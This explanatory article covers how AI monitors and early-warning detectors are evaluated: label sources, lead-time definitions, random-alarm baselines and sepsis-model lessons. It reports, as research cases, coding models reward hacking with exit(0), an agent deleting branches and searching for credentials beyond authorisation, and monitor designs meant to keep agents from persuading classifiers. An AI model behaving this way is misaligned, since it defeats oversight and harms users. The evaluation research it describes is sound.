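# Ground truth and labelling in evaluating AI monitors and early-warning detectors

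## What are monitors tested against, and what does "early" mean?

A monitor (or detector) of AI behaviour scores an AI model's writing, actions or internal activity and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Developers use monitors to block harmful actions, to pick out conversations for a person to review, and to decide when a model in training needs closer testing. To test a monitor, researchers run it on a set of cases and compare its alerts with outcome labels, which are recorded judgements of which cases were bad and, in some datasets, when each one became bad. The procedure that produces the labels is called the reference standard. It might be a program that searches a log, a written rule, a panel of reviewers or another AI model, and any of these can be wrong. Measured accuracy is therefore always relative to a particular set of labels, and a claim of early warning depends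 on the times in those labels, which are usually their least reliable part.

### What monitors read

Many current language models generate a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a second model could catch the first one subverting the tests in coding tasks by reading this text. Subverting tests is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* compared monitors across 24 test environments. In almost every setting, a monitor with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than one that had only the actions and final outputs.

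Other monitors are deliberately not shown the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The classifier is a language model that judges the agent's riskier actions before they run, and it receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file can contain planted instructions. A fast yes-or-no stage screens each action, and flagged actions go to a slower stage that reasons before deciding.

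A monitor can also read activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers with weights fitted to tell one condition from another. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained probes on three open models to flag repetitive degeneration, in which a response repeats itself until it hits the length limit. This failure is useful for studying timing because a reader can identify the token where it begins.

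The last kind of monitor works on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built one to detect emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, behaves harmfully across unrelated topics. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged its activations, and measured how far the average had drifted along seven directions representing traits such as harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. They then used a regression to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven measurements.

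### Counting hits and misses

Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints, from fine-tuning runs on three datasets that they had kept out of its calibration. Their labels marked 217 of these checkpoints as dangerous. The error rates they published work out to roughly these counts:

| | Dangerous by label | Safe by label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 213 | 5 | 218 |
| No alert | 4 | 246 | 250 |
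| Total | 217 | 251 | 468 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of bad cases on which the monitor alerts, which is 213 of 217 in this test, or 98.2%. The other 1.8% is the miss rate, or false-negative rate. Specificity is the share of good cases on which the monitor doesn't alert, which is 246 of 251, or 98.0%. The other 2.0% is the false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which is 213 of 218, or 97.7%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad, which is 46%.

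That base rate raises the precision. If only one checkpoint in a hundred were dangerous, a monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise about 98 correct alerts and 197 false ones among 10,000 checkpoints, so about two in three alerts would be wrong.

Some tests have no meaningful base rate. Anthropic measured its action monitor's false-alarm rate (0.4%) on 10,000 commands from employees' ordinary work, and its miss rate (17%) on a separate set of 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Calculating precision from these two rates requires an outside estimate of how common overeager actions are. If one action in a thousand were overeager (an invented figure), about one block in six would be correct. The 17% is also imprecise, since a single case among 52 changes it by two percentage points.

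Sensitivity alone is also easy to misread. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, because every planted command was dangerous, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured on other data.

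All of these figures depend on where the developer sets the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. Pick one bad case and one good case at random; AUROC is the chance that the bad one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{bad}} = s_{\text{good}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The measure is popular because it needs neither a threshold nor a base rate. It also has no place for time when each case gets a single score, and De Negri and colleagues give a rather brutal demonstration of this. They scored each response by its highest-scoring token, the standard practice, and included a "monitor" that looks only at length: it gives a score of 1 to the last token of any response that hits the 4,096-token limit, and 0 to everything else. Every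 looping response hits the limit and few healthy ones do. On Apertus, one of the three models, this rule reached an AUROC of 0.999, level with the trained probes, although it can never fire until the loop has used up the whole budget. Even alarms placed at random reached 0.89, presumably because a longer response gives chance more tokens to strike. (Plain accuracy is no better here. About 3% of Apertus's responses looped, so a monitor that never alerts is right 97% of the time.)

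Their remedy is to separate three tasks: classifying a finished response, detecting a failure under way, and warning before it starts. They first use separate data to set the alarm threshold at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Then they compare the time of each alarm with the labelled onset, the token at which the failure begins. If the labels don't include an onset, only the first task can be scored.

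### Where the labels come from

The simplest label is a directly observed event. Models being trained on coding tasks have learned to insert the command exit(0), which ends a program and reports success before the tests can fail. A text search shows whether the command is there, and the log records when the model wrote it, but few kinds of misbehaviour are this easy to identify and date.

A criterion-based label comes from a written rule. The checkpoint study labels a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6% of its scored answers are misaligned, so a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on insecure code counts as safe. The label still depends on many individual judgments, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grades each answer.

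Judged labels are verdicts from a human reviewer or an AI judge. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, used human labels for specification gaming, a broad term for exploiting loopholes in how a task is set. Two domain experts reviewed each candidate response, and it counted as gaming only if both agreed that the model was strategically pursuing the appearance of success. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, choose the labelling method according to what is being labelled. A program or one careful annotator can establish whether a command succeeded. Judging harmfulness or tone requires several raters, because they will disagree, and ideally they should not know the monitor's verdict.

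A judge may identify failures accurately but be less accurate about when they began. De Negri and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, decide whether each response that hit the limit was looping and quote the place where the loop began. People then checked its work on the test data. They confirmed 97% to 99% of its verdicts that a response was looping, depending on the model under test. Among the responses that both the judge and the reviewers called looping, the reviewers left the onset unchanged in 74% to 92%. Most of the corrections were small, but an early-warning claim depends on the accuracy of these onset labels.

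A provenance label records how a case was made, so nobody has to judge the case itself. Part of AutoMonitor-Bench uses an existing dataset that holds a secure and an insecure program for each coding task, and the label depends on which of the two the monitor is given. Anthropic's planted commands are labelled the same way, as are the 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft in its earlier tests. Such labels are easy to produce and, for planted commands, hard to dispute, but they are much riskier for trained models. One of the three datasets in the checkpoint study, a set of number sequences with sinister associations, was designed in earlier work to induce emergent misalignment, but it didn't do so in the study's four models. Labelling checkpoints by what the training data was supposed to do would have marked all 468 as bad, whereas 217 were bad by measured behaviour.

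### Four meanings of "early"

An alert is early only relative to some other event, and lead time is the gap between the two. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them, and issued a command to delete them. An alert on that last command comes before the deletion, and probably before the user has noticed anything, but after the agent has written out the command for anyone to read.

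For blocking, the most important meaning of "early" is *before the harm*. Anthropic's classifier runs before the command does, so every correct block is early, and the open question is how many dangerous commands it misses. Labellers have to record what the command would have damaged and when. The timing can require judgment. In another incident, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Labellers could date the harm from the search or from the first use of a credential it found.

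The checkpoint monitor supports a claim of "early" in the sense of *before the written criterion is met*. Nghiem and colleagues report that it fired at or before the 6% crossing in 20 of 24 dangerous runs. Dating that crossing requires a criterion-based label at every checkpoint. An alert at the checkpoint where the rate crosses 6% counts as a success. Even an alert ahead of the criterion may come after the behaviour began, because a model can give misaligned answers at a rate of 3% or 4% for some time before it meets the criterion.

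Testing whether a monitor warns *before people notice* requires a record of when people became suspicious, but nobody logs the moment a person starts to worry. Researchers instead use a recognition proxy, a recorded act that stands in for that moment. The problem is familiar in medicine, especially from hospital sepsis models. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) separates three times that are easily confused: when the chart records the event, when staff first did something that showed suspicion (such as ordering a blood culture), and when there was first enough evidence for someone to recognise the change. A model that alerts before the blood culture is ordered may still alert after a nurse has been uneasy for an hour.

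They ask for as-of labels to show that a model recognised a change that was already visible. Reviewers assign these labels using only the information available at the time. For AI systems, the obvious proxies are an employee refusing an action or an engineer opening an investigation. Some of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee did refuse, and that refusal could serve as a timestamp.

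*Before the behaviour is visible in output* is the most ambitious of the four, and what people usually mean when they propose reading activations. Its label has to be a position in the text. De Negri and colleagues put the onset at the first token of the first loop, although a loop reads like any other prose until it starts to repeat. An alarm during that first pass is therefore late by their label but still earlier than a reader could recognise the loop. With a chain of thought, evaluators must also choose which output to measure against, because the reasoning is itself output. A monitor that finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning is early relative to the cheating code, but the plan is already visible in the output.

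## How does the choice of event time create or erase a lead?

Suppose that a coding agent works through a long task in numbered steps, each one a command or an edit, and a monitor alerts at step 120. The log shows that the agent first tried to exploit a flaw in its tests at step 110. At step 130 it did its first real damage, overwriting a file that it had no permission to change. At step 150 its attempts became frequent enough to meet a written criterion for misbehaviour, and at step 200 an engineer reported the problem. The run is invented, but an evaluator could reasonably pick any of these four events as the one the monitor should have anticipated. Lead time is the time of the chosen event minus the time of the alert:

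$$L = t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{alert}}$$

| Chosen event | Step | Lead of an alert at step 120 |
|---|---|---|
| First exploit attempt | 110 | −10 |
| First harmful act | 130 | +10 |
| Written criterion | 150 | +30 |
| Human report | 200 | +80 |

The monitor alerted ten steps after the exploit attempt but 80 steps before the engineer's report. The four leads differ by exactly the gaps between the events, which the monitor does not control. If the engineer had taken another 50 steps to file the report, the lead over the report would have been 130 steps. A much worse monitor that alerted at step 190, 60 steps after the damage, would still have had a ten-step lead over the actual report.

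Comparisons between monitors are less sensitive to the choice of event time. The monitor that alerted at step 120 is 70 steps ahead of the one that alerted at step 190 whichever event the evaluator picks, because the event time cancels out of the difference. The choice still affects how many alerts count as "early", since both alerts came before the report but only the first came before the damage.

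### Alerts that come after people know

Yang and colleagues apply the same subtraction to clinical records. They write $t_{AI}$ for the alert, $t_E$ for the recorded event, and $t_r$ for the recognition proxy, such as a test order. Adding and subtracting $t_r$ gives

$$t_E - t_{AI} = (t_r - t_{AI}) + (t_E - t_r)$$

The first bracket is the lead over recognition. The second is the gap between recognition and the event, which depends on the illness and on the hospital's record-keeping. Delaying only the recorded event by $d$ adds $d$ to the second bracket, and so to the lead over the event, but doesn't change the lead over recognition. This holds for a fixed set of patients and alerts. A later event time can also change which patients enter the test, which is a separate source of error. In the example run, suppose that the user had typed an objection at step 115. The 80-step lead over the engineer's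 report is then the 85 steps between the objection and the report, minus the 5 steps by which the alert came after the objection.

Their Proposition S5 gives an extreme case of this, in which a model can perfectly separate patients who will have the event from those who won't, and alert arbitrarily far ahead of the event, yet issue every alert after the recognition proxy. The proof uses a hypothetical hospital where half the patients will develop a complication. At time 1, a clinician identifies exactly those patients and orders a test for each. At time 2, the model reads the orders and alerts for every patient with one. The complications occur at time $2 + d$, for any $d > 0$. The model's AUROC is 1, its lead over the event is $d$, and its lead over recognition is $1 - 2 = -1$.

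The evaluator needs a separate record of when people knew. Better timestamps for the event would not help, because the complications really do happen at $2 + d$. No information leaks from the future here either, since the orders were already in the record when the model read them.

The proof assumes an infallible clinician for convenience, and the proposition can't be used to estimate how often real alerts come after clinicians have recognized the problem (this has been measured for hospital sepsis models). It shows that a detector can have high accuracy and a long lead without giving people a warning they didn't already have. The same is true of an agent monitor that reads the user's messages. If the user types "why are you touching that folder?" at step 115, the monitor can detect the complaint, alert at step 120, and still be 80 steps ahead of the engineer's report.

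### Events dated by a report

Often the only date available for an event is the date someone reported it. In *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025) studied 93 substations, the units that transfer heat from a shared network into buildings. They generally didn't know when a fault had begun, so they measured detection against the customer's report. Their preferred model, a neural network that learns a substation's normal readings and flags departures from them, detected 60% of the faults before the customer reported them, with an average lead of 3.9 days.

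These detections are unlikely to be luck, because the precision Roelofs and colleagues report implies that the model flagged only about three of the 65 comparison periods of normal operation. But the lead includes the time each customer took to notice a cold radiator and call.

In one worked case, a customer reported having no hot water. A controller left in night mode had lowered the hot-water tank's target temperature to 10 °C. All three versions of the model detected the change about 24 hours before the report, but the fault had already happened by then, so the 24-hour lead reflects how long the customer took to report it. At least one version had also reacted five to six days before the report, to a change in a different heating circuit. The scoring rule counts the first alert in the test week as the detection, so an alert about something else can be credited with a longer lead than an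 alert about the fault itself.

Relying on reports also limits which faults enter the dataset. A fault that only wastes energy may never bother a customer, so it may go unreported and have no recorded date. An incident log for AI agents would also miss damage that nobody notices.

Cancer screening has a similar problem. Suppose a tumour causes symptoms at age 67, when it is diagnosed, and kills the patient at 70, three years later. If screening finds the tumour at 64 and treatment makes no difference, the patient still dies at 70 but now survives six years after diagnosis. Epidemiologists call this apparent gain lead-time bias. Here the interval grows because it starts earlier, while a late label makes a monitor's lead grow by ending it later, and neither change leaves anyone better off. Screening is therefore better judged by deaths, and a monitor by the damage it prevents. The alert at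 step 120 is valuable if someone can stop the agent before step 130. If it sits in a queue until step 200, it has prevented nothing, although its lead over the report is still 80 steps.

### What random alarms achieve

Some alerts will precede some events by luck. Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban (2010), in *Targeted Event Detection*, compared their detectors with a "proverbial monkey" that ignores the data and raises an alarm at each step with probability $\alpha$. Its false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, and its chance of alarming at least once in a window of $W$ steps is

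$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^W$$

The window was originally placed after the onset because the detectors were meant to react quickly, but the arithmetic is the same for a window before it. If a monitor raises alarms at random, with a probability $\alpha$ of 1% at each step, it will "warn" of 18% of events when the window is 20 steps long and 63% when it is 100 steps long. If the evaluator times the warning from the first alarm in the 100-step window, the average lead for the events it catches is about 59 steps. These figures would make a random monitor sound useful.

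Late labels give a monitor that alarms at random even more credit if the evaluator counts any alert since the start of the run. In the example, such a monitor would alarm before the damage at step 130 in 73% of runs, and before the report at step 200 in 86%. A lead time therefore can't be interpreted until the evaluator has stated the window for counting alerts and compared the monitor with random alarms at the same false-alarm rate.

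Researchers who predict epileptic seizures routinely make this comparison. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* counts an alarm as correct only if a seizure occurs in the 30 minutes following a ten-minute delay, which gives the patient time to take precautions. It estimates the probability of predicting a seizure by chance with the continuous-time version of the monkey's formula, $1 - e^{-\text{FPR} \times \text{SOP}}$, where FPR is the number of false alarms per hour and SOP is the length of the 30-minute period in hours.

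*Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* adds a significance test. If a chance predictor catches each event with probability $S$, its probability of catching at least $n$ out of $N$ independent events is

$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{N}{k} S^k (1-S)^{N-k}$$

Suppose a monitor alerts on 1% of steps and warns of eight failures out of ten. Random alarms at the same rate would do at least as well 23% of the time with a 100-step window, which makes the result unimpressive, but only about four times in 100,000 with a 20-step window.

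Matching false-alarm rates requires deciding what counts as one false alarm. One of the detectors that Stuetzle and colleagues tested did worse than the monkey at moderate false-alarm rates, even though its scores carried some information, because its alarms came in clusters. A detector gets no extra credit for alarming five times on the same event, while the monkey's scattered alarms land in more windows. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) counts every 30-minute evaluation separately, so a false alarm that lasts three hours counts as six. For someone reviewing an AI agent, 20 consecutive alerts on one run are probably a single interruption, so counting episodes would better reflect the burden on the reviewer.

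Random alarms are also a weak baseline when events tend to occur at predictable times. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict new episodes of mildew, dated from records of fungicide treatment. A baseline that used only the month warned of six of the eight episodes in the test year. The best models with only calendar information warned of seven, and models with only weather data did substantially worse. Growers may well spray by the calendar, so the models could have been predicting the spraying schedule. For an agent monitor, the equivalent baseline is the step number. If exploits usually come after many honest attempts have failed, a rule that always alerts at step 90 could achieve long leads.

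An evaluator can even build the lead into the test by accident. In *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, Sánchez Andreu (2026) withdrew the first version's early-warning claim about machine bearings. The original test ran 17 bearings until they failed and found a median lead of 190 minutes. It compared each bearing with its own behaviour during a baseline period that ended at 20% of its lifetime, a point that nobody can locate until the bearing has failed. Fifteen of the 17 warnings came within a minute of the end of that period. The lead was therefore mostly the remaining 80% of the bearing's life, and ranking the bearings by lead or by lifetime gave the same order.

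The audit then used a fixed period of elapsed time as the baseline for the nine bearings with suitable data. The detector now succeeded on six, with a median lead of 1.5 minutes, while a simple method using ten standard vibration measurements succeeded on all nine, with a median lead of 74 minutes. Nobody had recorded when the bearings physically began to fail, so even the 74-minute lead may not have come before the fault. An evaluation of AI agents would repeat the original mistake if it used the first fifth of each run as the baseline.

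### Leads that leave out the misses

A missed event has no alert and so no lead, which means an average lead covers only the events the monitor caught. Thakur and Sarkar (2026), in *Seeing Below the Limit of Detection*, point out that this makes a detector look better than it is if it flags only a few easy cases very early.

Suppose two monitors with the same false-alarm rate are tested on the same ten failures. The first flags two of them, with leads of 90 and 70 steps, for an average of 80. The second flags the same two with the same leads, and seven more with leads of 40, 35, 30, 30, 25, 20 and 20 steps. Its average lead is 40, half that of the first, even though it does at least as well on every failure.

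Thakur and Sarkar instead report early sensitivity, the share of all events that the detector flags at least a set time $w$ ahead, with the threshold fixed at a stated false-alarm rate:

$$\text{early sensitivity} = \frac{\text{number of events with } L \ge w}{\text{number of all events}}$$

Missed events stay in the denominator. With $w$ set at 30 steps, the timid monitor scores 20% and the other scores 60%.

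Thakur and Sarkar tested their detector, Span, on simulated patients with breast cancer that becomes resistant to treatment. Span looks for a rise in how often a series of blood tests picks up traces of tumour DNA, while the comparison rule uses only the latest reading. They set both thresholds to give a 10% false-alarm rate among patients whose cancer didn't progress. When resistance developed slowly, Span flagged 25% of progressions at least 12 weeks before they would show on a scan, compared with 11% for the comparison rule. Thakur and Sarkar built the simulator themselves, and it shares Span's central assumption about how faint traces behave, so these figures illustrate the measure well but are weak evidence that the detector works.

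Early sensitivity corrects the denominator but doesn't change the event from which the lead is measured. In the simulator, the scan comes a median of about 22 weeks after the tumour DNA reaches the test's detection limit, so flagging a progression 12 weeks before the scan is not very demanding. Span flagged only 14% of progressions before the DNA reached that limit. The comparison rule flagged 8%, mostly because of spurious readings.

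Roelofs and colleagues use a score with a similar purpose. They divide each lead by 24 hours, cap the result at 1, and give a missed fault 0. Without the cap, a few very long leads could dominate the average. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of failing computer chips, the detector with the longest mean lead averaged seven time windows, but its median was 1.5. Most detectors had a median of zero, so their first alert came at or after the onset for at least half the events.

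Even a good detector's lead can be nearly uninformative without the share of events it caught. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) reports both for rare episodes in the records of traded securities. As the permitted number of false alerts rose from 0.5 to 2 per security per year, the share of episodes the model caught rose from 11.5% to 42.5%, but the median lead rose only from 5.4 to 6.5 trading days. The test counted alerts from the ten days before each episode, so even random alerts would have a median lead of about 5.5 days. The model's skill is clearer from the share caught, which was 24% at roughly one false alert per year, compared with about 4% for random alerts.

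### Checks made at intervals

When an evaluator checks for a problem only every $k$ steps, a problem first seen at step $c$ began somewhere in the interval $(c - k, c]$, after the last clean check. Statisticians call this interval censoring. Recording $c$ as the onset can make the label almost $k$ steps late, and any delay lengthens the measured lead by the same amount. If the evaluator of the example run had applied the written criterion only at steps 100 and 150, the agent could have first met it at any step from 101 to 150, and the lead would lie between −19 and +30. Yang and colleagues treat the order of events inside such an interval as undetermined.

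The choice of event time matters for the checkpoint monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built. The monitor fired at or before the 6% misalignment threshold in 20 runs. In 16 of those runs, it fired at the same checkpoint where the label changed, and in the other four it fired at an earlier checkpoint. It fired late in four more runs. Checkpoints were ten training steps apart, and the monitor's mean lead was 0.4 steps, with a median of zero.

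Because the monitor ran only at checkpoints, an alert at the same checkpoint as the label could come up to ten steps after the model crossed the threshold. If the crossings were spread evenly between checkpoints, the true mean lead would be about five steps lower than the recorded one, making it a lag of roughly 4.6 steps. This weakens any claim that the monitor gives advance warning, but the monitor takes fewer resources than behavioural tests and could still be used to trigger them, as Nghiem and colleagues suggest.

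Infrequent checks are also more likely to catch slow failures than fast ones. Cancer screening finds a disproportionate share of slow-growing tumours because these are detectable for longer before they cause symptoms. Similarly, an agent that goes from its first exploit to serious damage in 20 steps can do so between two checks that are 50 steps apart. The monitor will then mostly catch slow failures in advance, and their average lead will be a poor guide to the lead on fast ones.

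A run may end before the event occurs, leaving no time from which to measure a lead. Yang and colleagues apply their formula only to cases in which the alert, the recognition proxy and the event all have a recorded time, and they ask evaluators to report the other cases separately. If the engineer had stopped the example agent at step 140, the run would never have met the written criterion, and an evaluator using that criterion would count the alert at step 120 as a false alarm. An evaluator using the first harmful act as the event would count the same alert as a correct warning that came ten steps early.

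## What did hospital sepsis models reveal about late labels?

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids promptly are less likely to die, so hundreds of American hospitals run models that score every patient several times an hour and alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Researchers have checked these models against very large sets of records. Because the records show both when a patient met the written definition of sepsis and when staff began to act, researchers can measure how much of a model's apparent early warning comes from a late label.

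### How researchers date the onset

No single test shows that sepsis has begun, so researchers apply a written rule to the patient's record. The usual rule in research, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the patient's organ failure score. Researchers infer the suspected infection from a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) together with antibiotics. The score must rise between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

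American hospitals report their quality of sepsis care under a different rule, SEP-1, which combines signs of inflammation with evidence of organ failure. A third rule, the Adult Sepsis Event, is used for public health surveillance and requires a blood culture, sustained antibiotics and organ failure.

These rules tend to record sepsis onset late, because a rule with several parts may not be met until the last part arrives, which might be a laboratory result. Clinicians don't wait for that last part before starting treatment, and SEP-1 gives American hospitals a reason to treat early.

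Sepsis labels can mark onset several hours after clinicians would have started treatment. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written accounts of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that alerted five hours before the labelled onset would appear to give a useful warning, but these clinicians would, on average, already have been treating the patient for two hours. Eight cases is a small sample, and people answering a survey about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward.

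Finding the onset date in a real record is also laborious, because some of the evidence is in free text. *Development and validation of an algorithm to identify severe sepsis onset* (2026) describes a program that builds timelines of inflammation, organ failure and documented infection, partly from clinical notes. Its developers checked it against 2,030 manually reviewed cases. The infection timeline shows when staff documented an infection, so even a careful reconstruction depends partly on when they recognised the problem.

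### The original Epic model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model computes a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record and converts it to a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. This disappointing result left open whether clinicians already suspected sepsis when the model's alerts were correct.

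In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied this using 77,582 adult hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%), under a definition that combined the SEP-1 criteria with the surveillance criteria. As a proxy for when clinicians recognised sepsis, they used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). In 3,193 of the septic hospitalisations (84.8%), at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The lactate test was most often the first.

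They then took the highest score in each hospitalisation, first from all the scores and then from only those before a cut-off time. Precision and sensitivity are calculated at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first treatment indicator | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

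The top row includes scores from after the patient had met the criteria, so it doesn't test prediction. The bottom row is the relevant test of whether the model warns doctors, and there the model did no better than chance. Its precision of 5% is about the base rate, so patients with an alert were about as likely to develop sepsis as patients in general. The published rates also imply that the model alerted on about a fifth of the patients who never had sepsis, which is about the same as the share of septic patients it caught before treatment.

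One likely reason is that the original model used antibiotics as an input, so an order for antibiotics can raise the score. The model then partly detects the doctor's suspicion of sepsis, as in the hypothetical hospital that Yang and colleagues describe.

Removing orders from the inputs would not fully solve the problem, because worried staff also measure blood pressure more often and ask for consultations, and a model can learn from either. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues of about 42.9 million hospitalisations, in which models received only administrative data and records of what the care team did, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models came close to the published performance of models with the full record.

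Kamran and colleagues also tested each kind of order separately. AUROC was 0.61 when they used only scores from before an order for fluids, but 0.53 for scores from before an order for a blood culture, which doctors may request when they strongly suspect sepsis. The choice of recognition proxy therefore matters too, because an evaluator who had used only fluid orders would have concluded that the model hardly depended on what doctors were doing.

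The original model could alert late even when the written criteria defined onset. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model's median lead over Sepsis-3 onset was 0 minutes, with an 80% interval from −6 hours 42 minutes to +12 hours.

### Lost clues or lost time?

An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information, which could explain the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 even if the model had not been copying doctors. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when the first treatment indicator appeared, compared with 79 when the criteria were met.

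In the first of two checks, Kamran and colleagues divided the septic patients into five groups by how many orders they had at the start of treatment. In every group, the model's predictions were worse before treatment than before patients met the sepsis criteria, although the difference shrank as the number of orders grew. This suggests that scarce data was not the only cause of the difference.

For the second check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. With the earlier cut-off, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. They concluded that both causes probably contributed.

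At face value, the earlier cut-off alone could have caused more than half of the fall, but I wouldn't rely on that fraction.

Nursing scores also contain human judgement, and Yang and colleagues warn that an earlier cut-off changes which patients and hours are tested. The difference between two AUROCs therefore doesn't measure how much of a model's performance depends on doctors.

The length of each stay also affects the result. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while half of the others stayed for more than 86 hours. The main text does not mention shortening the comparison stays to match, and a longer stay gives a noisy score more chances to reach a high peak. If each score had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, with three scores an hour, a five-hour stay would produce at least one alert 14% of the time and an 86-hour stay 93% of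 the time. Real scores are strongly correlated from one hour to the next, so the effect must be much smaller, but it could explain an AUROC below 0.5 even if the model does not rank sick patients as healthy.

However, some of this lost time reflects a real limitation of the model. If doctors usually act within a few hours of admission, a monitor has little time to alert them first.

### The updated model

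Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, including Michigan. They first measured performance up to the Sepsis-3 onset. Then they moved the cut-off to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture if that order came before the onset.

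| Health system | AUROC before onset | AUROC before recognition proxy | Median lead over onset | Median lead over proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC hardly moved. The leads cover only the patients whom the model caught, at a threshold that caught 60% of septic patients in each system. (The 10.3 hours for Oregon may be a slip, because the paper also gives that figure, with an identical spread, as a time from arrival to onset.)

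So the near-chance result applies to the original model and shouldn't be used to judge current ones. It remains relevant, though, because Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Both results can be right, partly because the models differ. Wong and colleagues also ran the original model in the background, and it did worse than the newer version in all four health systems. Its performance also fell when only predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis were counted. This comparison of the two versions is the fairest available because both were tested on the same patients with the same labels.

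The labels also differ between the two studies. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so its onset is tied to what staff do. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the updated model on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts health system without showing clinicians the scores, and repeated the test that Kamran and colleagues had devised. For Sepsis-3, restricting the scores to those from before the culture or antibiotic order didn't reduce the AUROC. But their version of Sepsis-3 defines onset as the time of the culture or the antibiotic, so the restriction could remove few additional scores.

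When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They still conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before recognition, which seems generous. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across thresholds and rises with the base rate, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. These opposite changes suggest that the restriction altered the mix of patients, as Yang and colleagues warn.

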